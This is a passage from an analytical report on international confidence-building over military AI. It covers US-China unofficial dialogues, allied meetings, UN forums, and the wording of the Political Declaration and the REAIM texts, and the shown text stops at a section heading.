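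Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts the value of hotlines because Beijing has left calls unanswered in the past. A proposal by Qi Haotian of Peking University, another member of the Chinese team, might make responding easier. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi wants governments to use such a channel only to establish whether an anomaly is real, faked, contained or spreading, and to leave blame for later. The first message would give the time, the affected sector, any signs of spoofing, the steps taken to contain the problem, and the sender's confidence about who was responsible. A duty officer could fill in most of this message without a political decision, though the last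 item might need one.

### Other closed meetings

While officials met in Geneva in May 2024, an unofficial US-China group gathered in Thailand. Its members included the retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, the group had earlier simulated an incident in which a faulty algorithm caused one fictional country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The players concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident if relations were tense.

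A former senior US official in the group says this persuaded the Chinese participants to go beyond general principles. The group then drafted standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its equipment, so the standards would have to convince each side that the other would find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

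Other meetings bring governments together with the companies that build military AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held one on 9–10 September 2026, with participants from defence and foreign ministries, industry, universities, NATO, the Red Cross and UNIDIR (SIPRI, 2026). They compared how states and companies take account of the laws of war when they design and buy these systems. SIPRI's wider project will produce recommendations for states. Confidence-building between rivals depends on some of the same work, though that was not the meeting's purpose. For example, a navy can explain why its autonomous boat rammed a frigate only if the manufacturer built the boat to keep the necessary records.

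At the REAIM summit in February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office held a closed roundtable with companies under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. UNIDIR (2026) reports that the companies discussed how others might misuse their systems and where checks on those systems fall short. The two UN bodies then launched voluntary guidelines for industry. UNIDIR also met CISS at the summit and discussed the Brookings–Tsinghua talks as an example of confidence-building. CISS already works with UNIDIR through UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which gives the results of those talks one way to reach other countries, as Meserole had hoped.

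### Objections and replies

Participants, especially the Chinese, may not be able to speak freely. The Chinese participants do sometimes disagree in public. At the January 2025 event, Lu Chuanying of the Chinese team said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believe they will. But this disagreement was about a technical forecast, and contradicting Beijing on military policy would be riskier. Schneider said at the same event that the United States had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for comparable statements from China. Schneider relies on the scenarios to take people away from their scripts. The scenarios probably do make it easier to discuss an accident, but a participant who does not know the navy's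 actual rules cannot reveal them in a game.

The talks also attract people who already believe in dialogue. Xiao says the dialogue has lasted partly because both teams are convinced that the subject is important. Their agreement may therefore be weak evidence of what officers who would never attend think. Dong replies that the experts are mapping their differences and do not need to agree. Not all the exchanges are friendly. In the group that met in Thailand, a Chinese official once suggested that a 75% safety level would be enough. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether the harm would be "One dead American?" The former US official who told this story was unsure whether it was a joke.

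Both governments can use the meetings to gather intelligence. The same former official assumes that someone at every meeting has the job of collecting information on the Americans, and welcomes it, because their message may reach Beijing faster through an intelligence report. This reasoning holds for information the Americans want China to have, such as how carefully they test weapons, but not for what a retired general might let slip in conversation. Shanahan says that he understands the critics and goes into every meeting with his "eyes wide open".

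### Did the talks prepare the 2024 nuclear statement?

The experts pass on much of what they learn to officials in person. The Americans who went to Thailand met Pentagon staff beforehand and planned to report back, and one of them described debriefing former colleagues "over a beer". On the Chinese side, CISS does research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, according to AsiaOne, whereas in Washington several agencies share the subject. It is therefore clearer in Beijing who should receive a proposal, but those people are diplomats. Qi says that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact", but still wants their results to get past bureaucratic barriers and influence military decisions.

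The best-known claim that an unofficial dialogue influenced governments concerns the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Kahl said that the Brookings–Tsinghua group had agreed on this aim and was proud that the leaders had endorsed it, but he did not say that the group had caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, went further and attributed the progress to the glossary. This is hard to believe, since the American glossary has no entry for nuclear decisions.

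The timing is consistent with the experts having had some influence. After the leaders' summit of November 2023, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended this understanding as an early success for the planned official talks. In April 2024 Hass and Kahl wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the two teams already agreed on human control of "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders' statement came seven months later. Its wording is also closer to the experts' version than to the broader promise the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. But China was reluctant and would probably have insisted on a narrow text anyway.

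China does seem to have been reluctant. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) argued in July that the idea had never appealed to Beijing as a negotiating point, because the Americans had already made the commitment and China would appear to be giving in to them. The experts' agreement was at least three months old by then and had not visibly changed Beijing's mind.

The statement also has simpler explanations. In May 2024, the US government had publicly asked China to make the commitment. Other experts had recommended it too, including Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, as they recall in War on the Rocks. CNAS (2022) had noted that nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision, so neither leader had to change much. The two governments could well have reached the same text without the dialogue. Its most plausible contribution was to show American officials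 that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle, and to give those experts time to explain it at home.

Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the governments. A memo from the Chinese team to the foreign ministry, dated before the statement and with similar wording, would show that the idea had reached the ministry. A Chinese negotiator could then say whether it had influenced the statement. An unusual phrase that appeared first in the unofficial talks and later in the official text would also be good evidence, but "human control" is too common a phrase to show a connection.

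A fair test would include the ideas that governments did not adopt, because participants tend to remember their successes. Around 2020, the group that later met in Thailand was working on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, but the two governments have announced no such code. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals in the 2026 essays.

A member of that group also told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results of the November 2023 summit without unofficial talks, because officials first had to become comfortable with the subject. Putting a subject on the agenda through unofficial talks may well be easier than changing a government's position. But AI might have reached the agenda anyway, since ChatGPT had already drawn enormous attention to it that year and both governments took part in Britain's AI Safety Summit the same month.

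The Geneva talks are evidence that the unofficial dialogue did not strongly influence the two governments. In April 2024 Hass and Kahl wrote that the dialogue had worked discreetly, partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly on military AI. The governments met in Geneva the next month, after nine rounds of unofficial talks, but according to Hass, they had not agreed on the purpose of the meeting.

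## Meetings among partner states

Governments find it much easier to discuss military AI with partners than with rivals. The United States hosted at least four meetings on military AI for partner states between March 2024 and June 2025, but held only one official session on AI with China in that period. Partners may come to understand each other very well through such meetings without affecting what an uninvited government believes.

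### What partners do when they meet

In the simplest activity, officials describe their national policies and answer questions about them. An official might explain who has to approve an AI system before soldiers use it, and colleagues from other ministries might ask what happens when the approver and the engineers disagree.

Partners can also compare their legal reviews of new weapons. Suppose two allied navies buy the same uncrewed boat, and the manufacturer issues a software update. One navy installs it at once. The other navy's lawyers treat the updated boat as a new weapon and hold the update back for six months to review it. During that time the two navies' boats look the same but behave differently, and a foreign captain who has learned how one reacts will misread the other. If the lawyers had compared their rules beforehand, they could have agreed on what counts as a new weapon.

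Comparing test methods can reveal that systems with the same reported accuracy differ in how often their alerts are correct. Suppose two armies each report that their software flags 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. One army tested it on pictures in which half the vehicles were tanks, and 95% of the alerts were correct. The other tested it on a busy road where one vehicle in 100 was a tank, and only about 16% of the alerts were correct, because false alarms from ordinary traffic far outnumbered the tanks. An officer who knew only the reported rates would trust both systems equally.

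Allies have good reason to care about such details because they operate within range of each other's weapons. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Neither government doubted the other's intentions. Partners therefore have reason to fear accidents involving each other's automated systems, even though they do not fear an attack.

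Table-top exercises let partners test their rules on an imagined case. Many governments have no such rules, and for them the meetings serve mainly as training. They can adapt another state's draft policy and find out whom to ask for help. The state that supplies the draft gains influence, because a ministry that starts from an American draft, for example, will probably adopt American terms.

### The AI Partnership for Defense

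The Pentagon's Joint AI Center (JAIC) founded the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020. Defense Daily's *JAIC Holds Virtual Forum with Allied Nations on Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists 13 states at the first meeting: the United States, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* reported in May 2021 that Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had joined by the third meeting, bringing the group to 16. It still had 16 members in 2025.

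| Meeting | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | September 2020, January 2021 | Ethical principles; preparing data |
| 3rd | May 2021 | Organising, recruiting and training staff |
| 7th | June 2023 | Data quality |
| 9th | April 2024 | Buying AI; partnerships |
| 10th | October 2024 | Putting responsible AI into practice |
| 11th | June 2025 | Choosing uses for AI and making them work |

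The partner states have met eleven times in less than five years, or about once every six months. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the founding office, has usually hosted the meetings online, though Norway's defence ministry co-hosted the seventh, according to CDAO. The ninth was also online (CDAO, 2024). CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) describes the tenth, held in a Virginia hotel, as the members' first in person. They held panel discussions and table-top exercises, and the hosts said the confidential setting made people candid.

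Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn. CDAO's accounts of the tenth and eleventh meetings name the topics and quote the American hosts, but they don't report any country's policy or any joint decision. A Chinese analyst who read both would learn that 16 defence ministries had discussed responsible AI, but would learn nothing about how their systems behave.

The Partnership's purpose is also closer to ordinary defence cooperation than to confidence-building. CDAO (2025) lists ethics among the Partnership's subjects, but also "AI-enabled interoperability" as an aim, meaning that members' forces can use AI together. At the June 2025 meeting, Douglas Matty, the head of the CDAO, told members that the question was no longer whether to adopt AI tools but how quickly, responsibly, collaboratively and strategically to do so.

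That meeting was still the newest entry on CDAO's blog in December 2025. At the earlier pace, a twelfth would have been due around then, but it is unclear whether it took place. CDAO, the host, had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence, but it lost rank in 2025 when the Pentagon moved it into the research and engineering branch. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts expected the move to sideline the Pentagon's AI work, while Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said it had helped the office move faster. Mapes was talking about getting AI to American forces, not about keeping up a dialogue with 15 other countries.

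The United States still holds other meetings with partners. In May 2026 the Pentagon hosted a digital summit of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Pentagon describes the summit as a forum for coordinating digital transformation. Five close intelligence partners can share more than a group of 16 can, but the smaller group is even further removed from the states that might misread its members.

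### Meetings under the Political Declaration

The United States meant its Political Declaration to lead to regular meetings. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, by Steene and Jenks, quotes the American description of the Declaration as the "beginning of a process", with a continuing dialogue among endorsing states. Shawn Steene helped develop the Declaration. Unlike the Partnership, the Declaration has an explicit confidence-building aim. A State Department summary, quoted in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024), mentions more transparency and communication and a lower risk of "inadvertent conflict and escalation".

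The State Department held the first plenary on 19–20 March 2024. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries, when 54 states had endorsed the text, so some countries attended without having endorsed it. Admitting them is useful because a government can listen to two days of discussion before deciding whether to endorse.

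The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The groups divided the Declaration's ten measures. One took "assurance", which includes testing and safeguards against failure, another took "accountability", which includes training and documentation, and the third took "oversight", which includes legal reviews. This division was sensible because testing and legal review usually need different experts. Sharing the chairs also made the process look less American, and in principle the other four countries could continue without the United States.

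It is unclear whether these meetings continued after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. The new administration turned against UN discussion of military AI, and the State Department post behind the Geneva talks with China disappeared. Yet the United States was still among the Declaration's supporters in May 2026, and the Partnership for Defense met five months into Trump's term, so the administration had no general objection to discussing military AI with partners. At an undated UN side event, recorded as UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the organisers promoted expert exchanges, shared good practice and training as existing activities of endorsing states, but the event could have taken place before the change of administration.

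The United States may have left its name on the Declaration but stopped organising meetings. If so, the Declaration has lost the meetings that were meant to turn its general promise into shared procedures. Alternatively, a working group on testing could still be meeting in private. Either way, a rival seeking reassurance from the process could not tell whether it still existed.

### NATO's review board

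NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and in October 2022 its defence ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put them into practice. The allies nominate the experts who make up the board, which first met in February 2023. Its first task was to write, by the end of that year, a certification standard that companies and military bodies could use to check that an AI project followed international law and NATO's principles.

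A certification standard has an advantage over a general exchange of views because someone must decide whether a particular system meets it, and that decision leaves a record. A Danish ministry that buys targeting software certified by a Dutch laboratory can ask what the laboratory tested, but a Russian officer cannot, and would probably see a NATO certificate as NATO's assessment of itself. It is unclear whether national ministries now apply such a standard.

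### Regional consultations before the REAIM summits

The consultations before the REAIM summits reach far more countries than the American or NATO formats. The Netherlands and South Korea organised five with local co-hosts in the first half of 2024. Four were held in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and the fifth, for Europe and North America, was held online. Afina attended all five and summarises them in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*.

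The four in-person consultations began with a day of forecasting exercises run by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Participants worked through several cases. In one, a state buys a foreign AI system for surveillance and reconnaissance. In another, commanders must decide quickly while tensions are high. A third concerns police decision-support software trained on public databases and synthetic data. Governments then presented their national approaches and discussed what hinders cooperation, how the laws of war apply and what should come next.

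The participants' concerns in these cases differ considerably from those of the United States and China. A country that buys its military AI abroad worries about whether the supplier has tested it, so learning how to question suppliers may help it more than any measure for preventing a clash between navies. The Santiago consultation also covered policing, border security and organised crime, in recognition of the region's security situation.

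States in most regions agreed on the importance of international law, human responsibility, training and regional dialogue. They differed over which risks matter most, how to regulate them and what the process should lead to. Afina argues that such differences need not harm cooperation as long as states coordinate and understand each other's reasons. This is true of laws and institutions, which can vary from country to country, but it is less reassuring when boats from two navies meet and follow different rules.

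The organisers held a second round in 2025. UNIDIR designed and ran it, and published a summary at the A Coruña summit in February 2026. The round covered buying AI, responding to incidents, managing crises and reducing risk, which are closer to the confidence-building agenda. Kenya hosted the African consultation in both rounds, one of the few signs that a state outside the main military powers treats the subject as its own concern.

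The consultations have a clearer public output than the Partnership because outsiders can read broadly what the participants said, but their future is less clear. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told the A Coruña summit that REAIM was at an "inflection point", and UNIDIR wants its future work to fit with the growing number of UN processes. In 2024 states had already asked for clearer roles for the many parallel forums. The number and depth of such discussions grew again in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, and a foreign ministry with two disarmament specialists can't send them to every meeting.

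### Do meetings of friends build confidence?

Supporters of partner meetings claim that partners develop safer practices together, that they can then take a common position to a rival, and that more states join over time, none of which requires the rival to attend.

Shared practice is the most convincing argument for these meetings, because safer allied systems prevent accidents whatever Beijing believes. If five navies program their boats to stop after a collision, a Chinese captain also has only one pattern of behaviour to learn. But this helps only if the captain knows the pattern, either from a published rule or from watching the boats at sea.

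A common position could make talks with a rival easier, since a promise that 16 states make in the same words is harder to misinterpret than 16 separate ones. It could also make the talks more rigid. Once partners have spent two years agreeing on a definition of human control, none will want to reopen it, even if China prefers another. An American diplomat who needs 15 other governments to approve each change in wording has little room to negotiate.

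Early evidence supported the claim that the group of supporters was growing. In January 2024 Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said that the 51 states behind the Declaration were "not just the usual suspects", as DefenseScoop reported. Two months later CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) called the text a blueprint for a growing consensus, and named Libya and the Dominican Republic among the new signatories. Growth then almost stopped, and by May 2026 the Declaration had only one more supporter than at its plenary. Even during the earlier growth, the states whose military AI the members feared did not join.

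The opposing view is that these meetings build a bloc. China preferred universal forums from the start. At the first REAIM summit in 2023, the United States presented its own framework while China recommended working through the UN, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. In December 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by Xinhua, condemned attempts to build a technological "iron curtain". He was complaining about export controls, not partner meetings, but a government that already believes it faces a hostile technology bloc will probably see a closed AI meeting of American partners as more evidence of one.

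The security dilemma gives the objection some force. The members of the Partnership may only want to use AI carefully, but they also say they want to use it together, and an outsider can't tell from a list of topics how much of the meeting served each purpose. China might reasonably conclude that the group will make a coalition more effective in a war over Taiwan. Meetings that are more useful to the members' armed forces also give a rival more reason to worry.

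The objection is weaker for the Declaration's plenary, where 60 countries discussed a public text, and weakest for the REAIM consultations, which covered every inhabited region, including some with serious rivalries. The objection also depends on China being less suspicious without the meetings. If the meetings stopped, the 16 states would still cooperate on weapons, bases and intelligence, but they would know less about each other's software. China also prefers the UN partly out of self-interest, because it has few allies to convene and the United States has many.

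Partner meetings seem to be a good way to prevent accidents and prepare for talks with rivals, but a poor substitute for those talks. To reassure an absent rival, the partners would have to publish some of what they agree on, such as the rules their boats follow near foreign ships, or invite the rival's officers to a session on safety at sea.

### The UN's first exchange on military AI

In principle, a meeting open to every state avoids the problem of rivals being absent. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a three-day informal exchange on military AI. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as open to all member states, the Red Cross, universities, campaign groups and industry. The office was to write a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security.

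The exchange took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. Experts described how armed forces use AI to find targets and recommend courses of action. Klare's example is the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. The United States did not attend, although its officials could best have explained how people checked those targets.

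Many participants feared that AI would speed up decisions, leaving officers less time to think and allowing errors to cause civilian deaths or unintended escalation. Many also said that people, not machines, must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Participants did not agree on a remedy. The options ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, suggested that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do next.

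A rival state was therefore absent from the universal meeting too. The meeting also had less time for detail than a smaller group would have. If 100 delegations each speak for ten minutes, they use almost 17 hours, which is nearly all of a three-day meeting and leaves too little time to compare test methods. However, a UN exchange can let a small country question a large one in public, provided the large one attends.

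The American absence followed a change of policy. The United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on military AI in 2024. In 2025 it voted against the resolution that set up the exchange, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats called the 2025 resolution a step on an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Since the resolution only arranged a discussion, they were objecting to where it might lead, and a softer agenda is unlikely to win over the United States.

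The UN's own officials do not expect it to produce a treaty soon either. In a lecture at Tsinghua University in the summer of 2026, Geiss called a global convention unrealistic in the current political climate. He proposed a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and wanted the United States and China to discuss it. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, also reports that Zhou Bo, the Chinese officer who called for confidence-building with the United States in 2020 and has since retired, thought the two countries should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe.

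### A new forum and the vote of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Geiss announced another UN forum on military AI, this one run by UNIDIR and due to open on 22 October. It is meant to bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners from around the world. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) observed that Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. The forum is part of a centre on AI, peace and security that UNIDIR set up that summer. The centre also works on industry standards and on the misuse of AI by armed groups.

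Geiss said that the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. An institute's forum can't vote on rules, so governments can fund it without accepting any obligation, and their contributions are weak evidence of their commitment. Still, the American contribution suggests that the United States objects less to talks at the UN than to rule-making in the General Assembly. If the forum ever brings American, Russian and Chinese officers into the same session, it will have done what neither the partner meetings nor the Geneva exchange did.

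On 30 October that year, the Assembly's First Committee again addressed military AI, adopting a resolution led by South Korea and the Netherlands with the support of 171 states. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, notes that the new version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. This goes beyond the informal exchange, but the phrase alone does not establish how often states will meet or what they will have to contribute.

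The General Assembly's plenary makes the final decision on First Committee texts, usually in early December. It normally confirms them, because every UN member sits on the committee. The plenary was voting on security resolutions on 3 December 2026, when it adopted a Chinese text on the peaceful uses of technology, but it is unclear whether it had also confirmed the military AI resolution by 6 December. At most 22 of the UN's 193 members opposed the AI resolution, abstained or did not vote in committee, and the vote total does not show whether the United States was one of them.

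If the reluctant powers do take part, they may weaken the outcome, as happened in the parallel UN talks on autonomous weapons. In the same session, 163 states backed a separate resolution on those weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But by the time the talks concluded in November, opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the result. States agreed to keep talking and left open whether future measures would be binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. That is a failure for treaty campaigners but may be tolerable for confidence-building, because a structured dialogue needs the main military powers to attend and answer questions, even if they refuse to sign anything.

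## Publishing national positions together

Talks and partner meetings inform only the governments that take part, but anyone can read a published position, including a rival that refuses to attend. However, the publishing government controls the wording, and readers cannot ask what it means.

How much a rival can learn from a published position depends largely on whom the position binds. Some positions are internal orders that a ministry has made public. Others are policy or diplomatic statements by a single government, or declarations that several states endorse.

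### Orders, policies and diplomatic papers

The best-known internal order is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that such weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the department's own officers and officials, but foreign governments cannot enforce it and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

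Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that neither version of the directive explains which level of judgement is appropriate. CNAS (2023) called the directive's wording on judgement a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, and thought any change to it would have been very significant. The War Department's summary of the directive also uses "appropriate" for other requirements, such as "appropriate care" by operators and "appropriate performance" by the weapon.

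The directive's wording permits more than a casual reader might expect. According to War on the Rocks, it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and the important human judgement comes before deployment. If a commander sends 20 drones to attack warships in a defined area for six hours and jamming then cuts the radio link, nobody approves the individual attacks. The commander may still have exercised appropriate judgement in choosing the area, the time limit and the weapon.

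The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, mines, systems that are not weapons, or the CIA. Software that recommends targets to a commander may therefore fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

Because the directive is public, outsiders can see when the United States sets out to change it. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had already adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth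 about the danger to American and allied forces. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

The letter is an example of how publication can constrain a government, since legislators can hardly defend a rule that nobody outside the ministry has seen. But a single memorandum was enough to start the rewriting. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Until this is known, foreign planners cannot be sure that the 2023 text still describes American rules.

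Britain's main document, the 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, sets out five ethical principles for defence AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. Because a principle such as "understanding" is too general to guide an engineer's daily work, the Ministry of Defence published internal instructions in November 2024 on how its teams should apply the principles. Britain described both documents in its contribution to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025). Foreign readers learn more from the two together because they can compare what Britain tells the world with what it tells its own staff.

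China submitted its 2021 position paper under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper makes recommendations on strategic security, military policy, law, ethics and research, but it is a diplomatic document and did not change Chinese officers' orders. In its 2025 contribution to the UN, China urged every government, and those of the major powers above all, not to use AI to pursue "absolute military superiority". It also called for human control of "relevant weapons systems", a phrase that does not make clear which weapons China means.

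An internal order is usually better evidence of a state's intentions than a diplomatic paper, because it affects the state's own forces, though it could still have secret exceptions. China told the A Coruña summit in 2026 that it would "maintain policy transparency", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Publishing the rules its officers follow would be a straightforward way to do so.

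### The Political Declaration

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is the main joint text written under American leadership. It lists ten measures that states "should" take and six pledges about what they "will" do next, including implementing the measures. Its definition of AI covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. An outsider could check only some of the measures, and most of those only in part.

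| Measure | What endorsing states should do | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt and implement the principles | Adoption, if the state publishes its rules; implementation, hardly |
| B | Take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Whether a review procedure exists, but rarely what a review found |
| C | Have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications" | Whether the ministry has named such officials |
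| D | Take "proactive steps" against unintended bias | No |
| E | Ensure that staff exercise "appropriate care" | No |
| F | Make methods and data open to their own "relevant defense personnel" | No |
| G | Train users to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily | In part, through joint courses or published manuals |
| H | Give each system "explicit, well-defined uses" | Only if the state publishes them |
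| I | Carry out "appropriate and rigorous testing" | Whether testing rules exist, but not the results |
| J | Have "appropriate safeguards" against failures | Sometimes, if a vehicle malfunctions in public view |

Six of the ten measures contain "appropriate" or "appropriately". The word is sometimes justified, since a logistics program and a missile need different amounts of testing. But each state decides for itself what is appropriate, so a rival cannot identify a particular act as a breach.

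Measure F calls for openness only within the ministry. A state complies if its own auditors can inspect the data behind a targeting system, even if no foreigner sees that data. This may well make the system safer, but it gives rival states nothing to inspect.

No measure in the declaration requires a person to approve a strike. The preamble places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", and under measure G trained people should make judgements about how to use the systems. A state could therefore endorse the declaration and field a drone that selects its own targets. This is consistent with American policy, but it may surprise readers who expect a declaration on responsible use to guarantee human control.

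In one of the six pledges, endorsing states promise to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. This pledge is the easiest to check because anyone can find out whether a government has released anything, although the government chooses what to include. Steene and Jenks stress that measure A involves work inside defence organisations as well as a political endorsement, so a ministry that has taken it seriously should have something to report.

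The version that the United States issued in February 2023 was firmer about shutting systems down. As quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, it said that states should build military AI so that they can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The final text mentions this ability only as an example of an "appropriate" safeguard. The first version also said that states should discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI, which the final text leaves out. Both changes probably made it easier for states to join, but they removed two of the more specific points. Such points may be easier for other states to check. For example, a foreign navy might one day see whether a runaway boat can be stopped, and a country that buys a system can ask the seller how to switch it off.

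Sources give different numbers of endorsers, partly because the list grew and partly because some sources exclude the United States. Steene and Jenks give 32 states as of 1 November 2023. Later that month, Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* reported that 45 foreign governments had joined the United States, for a total of 46. Akin counted 54 states in March 2024. In May 2026, CNAS wrote of 54 countries besides the United States, or 55 in all. Peru attended the March 2024 meeting as an observer and endorsed the text afterwards, so at least one state joined after Akin's count. The best available estimate is about 55.

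China has never endorsed the Declaration, although some accounts say it has. The mistake is easy to make because the United States presented the first version in February 2023 at the REAIM summit in The Hague, where China signed a different text. When the Declaration formally began in November, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that China was "notably absent".

### The three REAIM texts

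In The Hague, China signed the Call to Action, the first of three documents from the REAIM summits. The Blueprint for Action followed in Seoul in 2024 and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña in 2026. None of them is legally binding.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 points | 20 paragraphs | 28 paragraphs |
| Role of humans | They "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions | "Appropriate human involvement" | Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement |
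| States attending | About 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Endorsing states | About 60 | 61 | 35 at the summit, 45 later |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |
| China | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |

The Hague summit grew out of a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The summit produced a much milder document, in which states promised "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). DutchNews counted 60 signatories, while the Netherlands later told the UN that 57 other countries had joined it. Courthouse News named China among the signatories and reported that another 20 countries had attended without signing, for reasons that were unclear at the time.

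The Seoul text is more specific. One of its 20 paragraphs, all printed in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), lists five uses of AI that deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reports that 96 states sent government representatives. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that 61 countries endorsed the text and that China joined the ministers' discussion but did not endorse it.

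Two passages in the Blueprint may have put China off. One repeats the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France on human control of nuclear weapons, which is broader than the sentence Xi accepted two months after the summit. The other calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors". The Blueprint does not define such actors, and a government subject to American chip controls could easily read the passage as support for those controls.

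The *Pathways to Action* builds on the Blueprint but contains neither passage. China still declined to endorse it, so either China objected to something else in the texts or it no longer wanted to endorse any document from this forum.

The 2026 REAIM text moves from principles towards practical steps. It recommends training soldiers before they use a new system, updating risk assessments as conditions change, and testing each system for its intended use. It also encourages each state to name an official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate its work. This recommendation is easier to check than most, because foreign diplomats can ask for the officer's name and contact details.

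The qualifiers are strongest where the text deals with other states. For example, governments need to share their legal-review methods only "where consistent with national security". If a neighbour asks how a state checks that its targeting software is lawful, the state can refuse on security grounds and still act consistently with the text, even if its reason is poor, because it is the only judge of its own security. A diplomat can still cite the text when asking, and the neighbour would learn something from repeated refusals.

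### Why so many states declined in 2026

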